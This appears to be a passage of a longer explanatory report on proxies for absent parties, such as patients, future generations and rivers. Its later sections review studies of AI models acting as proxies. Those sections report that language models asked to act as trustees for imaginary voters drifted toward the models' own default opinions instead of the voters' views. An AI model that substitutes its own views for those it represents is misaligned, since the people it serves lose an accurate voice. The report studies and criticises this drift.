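Some relatives deliberately depart from the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of proxies, mostly white, educated American women, paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers asked 26 people who had made such decisions for their views on software that predicts what a patient would choose. Most liked the idea, but a major theme was that the proxy, not the patient's preferences, should determine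 how the decision is made. Five would not use the software because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. American doctors, by contrast, largely think the patient's wishes should come first.

People a hospital appoints as delegates often act as trustees. A legislature that gives representatives a narrow mandate should expect some of the same behavior.

### When there is nobody to ask

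All these studies depend on comparing the proxy's answer with the patient's own. Even the patient's answer is imperfect, because a healthy person describing what they would want in a coma is also making a prediction.

A trustee for a language could take a similar test. The Welsh Language Commissioner might predict how Welsh speakers would divide a budget between schools and broadcasting, and researchers could then survey the speakers. The result would show how well the commissioner knew their preferences, but not whether the budget they preferred would keep the language alive.

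Predictions about what unborn people will want can't be checked until those people can be asked. Researchers could seal today's predictions and open them in 2060, or look for old predictions about what people would want now. But decisions made in the meantime help to shape what people want. If a town replaces a marsh with a shopping centre and the residents' grandchildren grow up fond of the shopping centre, that doesn't prove that the trustee who argued for keeping the marsh was wrong.

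Waiting doesn't show whether a river's guardian judged correctly, but researchers could measure how often several guardians agree about what is good for the river. If they agreed, the choice of guardian would matter less, but they could all be projecting the same human preference.

### Whether the public would accept such proxies

The closest figures on public support for representing future generations concern children who are already alive. Katsuki and Hizen cite an online survey in Japan about giving parents extra votes on behalf of children too young to vote. Approval was 68.2 per cent among parents of such children, 44.5 per cent among adults without children, and 31.5 per cent among parents whose children had reached voting age.

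The people who would gain a vote liked the idea most, so support may have depended as much on who gets the power as on concern for the young. Nobody alive would gain a vote as directly from a commissioner for the unborn, which could make the post less divisive or leave it without natural supporters.

Katsuki and Hizen describe an online experiment in which parents voted on how much of their money to give to organisations that benefit future generations. With one vote each, mothers of young children voted for larger donations than other people. When they received a second vote on behalf of their children, the difference disappeared. This result, together with the finding that voters turned selfish when someone else got an extra ballot, suggests that a formal vote for the future can weaken the goodwill it is meant to express.

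A survey experiment could directly test whether support for a commissioner depends on the commissioner's powers. Everyone would read about the same commissioner, but the powers would vary at random. Some people would read about an adviser, others about an official who can delay a bill, and others about one with a veto. The survey should also name a decision that the commissioner would block, because people who approve of a guardian for future generations in general may feel differently about one who stops a motorway they wanted.

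## AI systems as proxies: proposals and tests

The proxies in those experiments were people, but a language model could take their place. Writers who propose this sometimes also discuss giving absent parties a say over AI itself. A government could adopt either idea without the other. A commissioner for future generations could comment on a law about powerful models on behalf of the unborn. A planning committee could use a model to represent a river's needs, even if nobody had consulted the river's guardians about the model's training.

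### A say over how governments control AI

On 22 September 2024, the United Nations' 193 member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which has two annexes. One annex, the Declaration on Future Generations, commits governments to consider the interests of people not yet born. The other, the Global Digital Compact, sets out aims for digital technology, including AI.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a special envoy to promote the declaration. The member states "took note" of his proposal, a diplomatic phrase that neither approves nor rejects it. According to Tilbury's *Future Generations in Global Governance* (2026), a senior official said soon afterwards that the appointment would come within weeks. In June 2025 the member states' budget committee declined to fund the post. The UN's progress-tracking web page, *Paragraph 32(a)*, describes the appointment as "temporarily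 on hold" because of the organisation's finances and reforms.

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, according to Massoud (2026) in *US envoy says next UN Secretary General should be chosen on merit*. On 17 November the UN still had no successor, as Kossaify (2026) reported in *Why the world is still waiting for its next UN secretary-general*. The envoy's appointment may therefore have to wait for a secretary-general who did not propose the post.

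The envoy would have had no power to stop anything. *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, by the foresight organisation SOIF, lists the duties as helping governments apply the declaration, connecting it with other negotiations, and getting UN bodies to act on it. SOIF wants philanthropists to pay for the envoy. That would bypass the budget committee but make the envoy dependent on donors. Because the envoy would comment on AI, a donor with shares in an AI company would create a conflict of interest.

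Tilbury describes less visible work that continues, with plans for a network of contacts across UN bodies, a group of supportive governments led by Jamaica and the Netherlands, and a high-level review of the declaration in 2028. She contrasts the stalled envoy with the European Union, which adopted a strategy on intergenerational fairness in March 2026 and has a commissioner responsible for it. She advises the European Commission, so she is not neutral. One of the strategy's tools, a "Youth Check" on major proposals, also concerns young people who are already alive.

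Neither annex explains how the promise to future generations should affect the rules for AI. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025), a brief for the Stimson Center in Washington, tries to connect the two. It warns that short-sighted rules could concentrate power in a few hands, and it proposes two bodies. A Global AI Foresight Network would let governments, businesses and researchers exchange ideas about how AI may develop. An Earth Stewardship Initiative would review how the world manages shared goods, which the brief takes to include AI, and could take over the UN's disused Trusteeship Council.

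Both bodies would be advisory, and neither would have a member appointed to represent future generations. The brief relies instead on methods for thinking about the future, which differ in how much they depend on the participants' values. In scenario planning, participants consider what might happen, so they can agree that an outcome is possible even if they dislike it. Backcasting depends more on their values, because they choose a future they want and work back to the steps that would lead there.

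### Adding the Earth to a model's training

In *Beyond Human Values*, Morris and Peng propose changing AI systems directly. They start from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. A wetland affects this process only if the raters care about it.

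Morris and Peng's alternative, "Reinforcement Learning from Earth Feedback", would also reward a model for taking account of what the planet's systems need to remain stable. The extra signal would come from five sources:

1. the planetary boundaries, which are limits that scientists have proposed for nine processes affecting the whole Earth
2. computer models that project how the planet will respond to human activity
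3. the ecological knowledge of Indigenous peoples, with their consent and under their control
4. databases of the environmental cost of products from raw material to disposal
5. sensors that measure present conditions

In the proposal's example, a company asks an AI system how to maximise its quarterly profit. A system trained only on human ratings looks at costs, production rates and logistics, and recommends the most profitable plan. The proposed system also looks up emissions, water use and harm to wildlife, and shows the company several plans with their trade-offs.

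Much of this would not need a new kind of training. A developer could give an ordinary model access to the same databases and instruct it to report what it finds. Training would matter more for what the model does without such an instruction, such as whether it mentions the river when a manager asks only about profit.

It would also usually require developers to combine the signals, because they need one number for each answer to adjust a model. Displaying trade-offs avoids this problem. Morris and Peng admit that nobody can merge carbon levels, extinction rates and freshwater depletion into one signal without value judgements, which they consider as consequential as the technical choices. If electricity from the valley's dam replaces coal, the carbon signal favours the dam, while the salmon count favours leaving the river alone. Whoever decides how much carbon counts relative to salmon therefore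 decides what the model will recommend. This is the same weight problem as before, but the weights are now set in the training of a system that may advise thousands of valleys.

A reader who commented on the proposal raised a more basic problem by asking whether the Earth wants to stay the same or to change, and how. The planetary boundaries are based on the assumption that stability is the goal. That goal is sensible for people, who have built their farms and cities for the present climate, but it is one that people chose.

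Morris and Peng also want an independent organisation to test models' environmental reasoning, checking whether they mention environmental costs unprompted and treat the planetary boundaries as real limits. They say that no such test existed when they wrote, although one called CompassionBench already assessed models' compassion towards animals. A high score on that kind of test shows that a model's answers match the test designers' view of compassion, but not whether they match what a hen would say. The designers may well be right about hens, whose pain is easier to recognise than a river's interests, but a model trained to pass their test would adopt their values.

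### Four jobs for an artificial voice

*Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) is an early statement of the other idea, using AI to speak for absent parties. Scheuermann and Aristidou use the term "AI Voice" for text, sound or video in which an AI system expresses the interests of people or things that nobody hears from. They separate the right to speak in a decision from the right to help make it, which gives four roles.

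| Role | Speaks | Decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator | No | No | Reserves time on a meeting's agenda for absent parties |
| Consultant | Yes | No | Advises on how a growing city would affect nearby ecosystems |
| Optimizer | No | Yes | Divides money among conservation projects |
| Collaborator | Yes | Yes | Argues, proposes and votes on a wildlife board |

A consultant resembles the Welsh commissioner, whose advice officials can ignore, and a collaborator resembles the director for nature at Faith in Nature. The facilitator has the least power but may still help, since a reminder that successors exist was enough to change some people's choices in the experiments.

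The optimizer is the most doubtful of the four. Scheuermann and Aristidou suggest that it could fund projects objectively by scoring them on measures such as species preservation and habitat quality. But a project that saves one rare frog may do little for the rest of the marsh, so the ranking depends on how much weight each measure gets. An optimizer also doesn't argue for its decisions, so people who lose out have less to contest.

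Scheuermann and Aristidou see ethical problems with giving AI systems a right to decide. They want experts and affected groups to help design each system and decide which rights it has, developers to disclose their training data, and users to learn enough to question the results. These safeguards work best for groups that, unlike salmon, can take part.

### Proxies for people who could answer

Researchers at the United Nations University in Macau have suggested using AI proxies for future generations in climate decisions. Albrecht (2025), who quotes them in *AI Agents in Global Governance*, is working on a related project about living people, in which two animated figures, "Ask Amina" and "Ask Abdalla", answer questions as a refugee and a combatant from the border between Sudan and Chad. A language model writes their answers using documents that another AI system helps to select.

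Albrecht argues that such figures should add to people's own participation and never replace it, because taking part is a right and builds trust. He wants affected communities to know about their proxies and be able to opt out. He also thinks people should be able to adjust a digital version of themselves until it matches their priorities. Refugees can do all of this if someone gives them the means, but the unborn can't correct a proxy or opt out of one. Researchers can also ask real refugees the same questions they ask a proxy and compare the answers.

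Shareholders are easier still to consult, though most do not bother to vote. Many own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them at company meetings. When the fund company Vanguard let some investors choose a voting policy, only 2 per cent of those eligible took part. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose that each investor should have an AI representative, which learns from the investor's stated views and estimates the probability that the investor would support a proposal. The fund weights each probability by the investor's share of the money and adds them up:

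support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

Here v₁ is the first investor's share of the fund and p₁ is the probability that this investor would vote yes. The proposal allows the fund either to add the probabilities, weighted by share, or to round each one to a yes or no first. This choice can reverse the result even when the predictions are the same. Suppose Ana owns 60 per cent of a fund and has a 40 per cent probability of voting yes, while Ben owns 30 per cent, Cleo owns 10 per cent, and each has a 90 per cent probability. Adding the weighted probabilities gives 60 per cent support, so the fund votes yes. If the probabilities are rounded first, Ana counts as a no, support falls to 40 per cent, and the fund votes no.

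AI representatives for investors would begin as delegates. Later versions might predict how investors would vote if they had time to study each issue, which would make them more like trustees. Researchers could check the delegates against real votes. Checking the later versions would be harder, but researchers could compare their predictions with the votes of investors who had spent a week studying an issue. The proposal also cites evidence that language models predict the opinions of majorities better than those of minorities and can caricature groups, although detailed interviews with individuals seem to reduce both problems. A proxy for a small language community would need to be checked for both, and speakers of the language could do this.

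### Mirroring voters or judging for them

Fulay also led an experiment on how much a model's own leanings matter when it judges on people's behalf instead of mirroring them (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, *From Delegates to Trustees*). The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. They then tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. All four are much older than the leading models of late 2026.

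As a delegate, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how well off a yes vote and a no vote would leave the person, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it did this for six five-year periods, and the researchers added the scores using a discount factor, α:

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

The trustee votes for the option with the higher total. Suppose yes scores 40 in the first period and 70 in each of the other five, while no scores 60 throughout. If all periods count equally (α = 1), yes wins 390 to 360. If each period counts half as much as the one before (α = 0.5), no wins about 118 to 108. In another version, the model gave each option one short-term and one long-term score.

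The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, with no voter in view. They call this its default.

On contested issues such as immigration and the minimum wage, where experts have no settled answer, the trustees moved towards the defaults. The table shows the share of votes that matched the model's own opinion.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee for long-term interests |
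|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

On average across the models, 59 per cent of the imaginary voters supported more immigration when the models acted as delegates, and 92 per cent when they acted as trustees. But on the minimum wage, Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default less often when it acted as a trustee than when it acted as a delegate.

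Voters who disagreed with the defaults moved the most. Agreement with the models on contested issues rose from 19 to 62 per cent among Republicans and fell from 92 to 86 per cent among Democrats. It rose from 54 to 76 per cent among people earning less than $50,000, but only from 73 to 78 per cent among those earning over $100,000.

Experts broadly agreed on the other set of issues, which were carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. Acting as trustees usually brought the models closer to the experts. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 per cent to nearly 100, and Republicans' agreement with the experts across these issues rose from 68 to 87 per cent. GPT-4o mini was an exception, partly because its answers on tariffs and modified food changed with the wording.

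On every issue where experts agreed, the models' defaults already matched the experts' view. A drift towards those defaults could explain both why the AI trustees agreed with experts on these issues and why they seemed biased on the others, so the results do not establish that an AI trustee is reliable where experts agree. A better test would include issues on which a model's default contradicts the experts, to see which of the two its trustee follows.

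Defenders of the models can point out that a trustee is supposed to depart from people's expressed wishes, as Burke did. More immigration might benefit these voters in the long run, and the experiment cannot rule this out, since the voters were imaginary and the experts disagree. But defenders should be troubled that voters with very different lives ended up with the same view, which was usually the model's.

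An AI proxy for the unborn or a river would have to use the trustee's method, the method where a model's default had the most influence.

### How the job description changes the proxy

A model also needs instructions about whom it represents. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested how much those instructions matter in a game about environmental policy. Four copies of a model played an industrialist who chose whether to pollute, a government that chose whether to regulate, an activist who chose whether to campaign, and a citizen who chose whether to buy cheap or green products.

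The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, the environmentally friendly choices formed an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for the industrialist to pollute and everyone else to let it happen. In one of these, a trade embargo had cut off the parts needed for clean production.

The researchers varied whether players received a description of their character's motives and whether they received a full table of how well each player would do under every combination of choices. They ran each combination of these conditions five times on four fairly small open models.

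When given the character descriptions, the players almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when the table showed that it was best for each of them. When given the table but not the descriptions, one version of Alibaba's Qwen model reached it in 90 per cent of runs, and a smaller version in 65 per cent. Llama and Mistral never reached it under any condition.

The polluting equilibrium requires all four players to cooperate, so an activist who campaigned in every scenario would be enough to prevent it, even if other players with descriptions did not go green. People who appoint an activist might want that. But the table was supposed to show what was good for each player, and the players with descriptions did not follow it. A model told that it is the guardian of a river might likewise oppose a dam even after reading evidence that the dam would not harm the river.

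Small changes in wording also affected the outcome. The researchers tried seven versions of the descriptions in each scenario, without changing the game, and got more than two different outcomes on average and as many as five. An official who writes "passionate defender of the river" instead of "representative of the river" may think of it as a matter of style, and could change the outcome without intending to. Manoranjan and Gaikwad did not test larger models, which might follow the evidence more closely.

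### A reservoir in Chile, without the river

*Who Speaks for the Water?* (Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the parties in a real dispute over a proposed reservoir in the Longaví River basin in central Chile. The researchers based the characters on interviews, a survey of 293 water users, and 456 press articles and official documents. They created 75 smallholders, 25 larger farmers, three heads of irrigation canals, a forestry company and the state agency behind the project. Two of the four scenarios also included the organisation that manages the river's water rights and an environmental group.

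The simulation covered 24 months. Each month, the program paired some of the characters. The model, a small version of Qwen, wrote an argument from one to the other, then the reply. A separate part of the program judged whether the listener had changed position. A summary of the month's arguments became part of every character's instructions for the next month.

About 41 per cent of the characters supported the reservoir at the start, but support fell to zero in every scenario. Depending on how often the characters talked, this took 14 or 10 months without the two extra organisations and 8 or 7 months with them.

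No character spoke for the river, which is a disappointing answer to the question in the paper's title. The environmental group came closest. Environmental arguments made up 1 per cent of all arguments without the group and 4 per cent with it. The group changed the listener's mind in two of three conversations in one scenario and in one of four in another, but these are too few conversations to show that it was persuasive.

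The simulation also doesn't show that the people of Longaví would reject the reservoir. Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues acknowledge that the model may lean towards opposition, since its training texts probably contain a lot of criticism of large infrastructure projects. Real communities seldom become unanimous in a year. The survey made the characters' circumstances realistic, but the model still generated their arguments, and a model with the opposite leaning might have made them all support the reservoir. Repeating the simulation with a second model and the same survey data would be an easy way to test this.

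### One company, many absent parties

Suppose a government uses one company's model to represent its rivers, its minority languages and people not yet born. The legislature might write a mandate for each, and officials would turn the mandates into instructions and choose the documents the model consults. The company would already have shaped the model's defaults in training. All three would have some influence over the proxy's values, and the tests suggest that the company's training and the officials' choices can each change the result.

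A large random panel of people limits the effect of any one member's peculiar views, but a panel of copies of one model does not. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's training has given its model the strict view of rivers, a panel of 101 copies has the same 30 per cent chance of holding it. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of AI trustees could give the companies that supply them a great deal of power, and could make decisions so uniform that the same error occurs everywhere. A model with an odd view of motorways could affect every country that uses it, whereas a Welsh commissioner with the same view affects only Wales. A software update could also change how the model represents rivers in all those countries overnight.

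The company that supplies an AI representative may also have an interest in the decision. The office of the Welsh future generations commissioner, for example, called for a pause on AI data centres. If the commissioner had been an AI model, its supplier might have been planning to build a data centre. Uttarakhand's rivers had a similar conflict of interest when their lawyer also worked for the state.

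Morris and Peng compare Ecuador's constitution with the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its models. Anyone in Ecuador can go to court to enforce the rights of nature, whereas Anthropic wrote its principles itself and, according to Morris and Peng, gives outsiders no formal way to contest them. A customer who dislikes the principles can choose another company's model, but a river depends on whoever signs the contract on its behalf to make that choice.

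A government could leave that choice to people with a better claim to make it. A Māori-language body could choose the model, write its instructions and stop using it, as Albrecht wants people to be able to do with digital versions of themselves. The Whanganui's guardians could use a model to read consent applications and still sign their own submissions. In both cases people would remain answerable for the model's output, and its role would be closer to that of staff than of a trustee.

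### Inspecting, rerunning and comparing

Defenders of AI proxies reasonably reply that a model's values are easier to test than a person's. Researchers can give a model the same case a thousand times, change one sentence of the mandate, or give the case to a rival model. Testing for imposition requires working out what another trustee would have done. With human trustees the answer is usually a guess, because nobody can rerun the M4 inquiry with a Sophie Howe who has a different outlook.

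The experiments support much of this reply. Fulay and colleagues could measure how far the models drifted towards their defaults because they could run each voter through both methods. Manoranjan and Gaikwad could remove a character's description and leave everything else unchanged. Relatives who speak for patients similarly drift towards their own wishes, but researchers cannot rerun a particular relative's decision.

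Rerunning a proxy shows how much its answer varies, but not which answer is right. When seven descriptions of the same character lead to several outcomes, somebody has to choose which description to use, and that choice is partly like appointing a trustee. An official who has seen all the results could choose the description that produces the outcome they prefer. Publishing the description before the case arises would make this harder.

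Comparing rival models reveals only the values on which they differ. It would have shown the contrast between Qwen and Llama in the pollution game, but it would have been much less useful on immigration, where all four models that Fulay and colleagues tested favoured immigration more when acting as trustees. Companies train their models on similar texts, so agreement among rivals may reflect a shared leaning. Human guardians who agree may also share a leaning, but they have not all learned from the same large body of text.

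Inspection also depends on access to the model. The researchers who ran Qwen, Llama and Mistral could download the models, and anyone else can do the same to check their work. If only the owner can run a model, outsiders can inspect only what the owner allows, and they can't repeat an old decision once the owner has withdrawn that version. A public body that wanted to rely on the defenders' reply would have to write the rights to inspect the model and rerun old versions into the contract.

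Before giving any model a vote, the valley could try this by sending the river trustee's mandate and the salmon study to five companies' models, each with seven wordings of the instructions, and collecting 35 scores for the smaller dam. If the trustee's weight is 40 and the other two options are scored as before, any score above 4.5 leads to the smaller dam. If all 35 scores were above 4.5, the choice among these models and wordings would not affect the result, although all of them might still be wrong about the river. If some scores were above 4.5 and others below, whether the valley built the smaller dam would depend on which company won the contract and who wrote the instructions.
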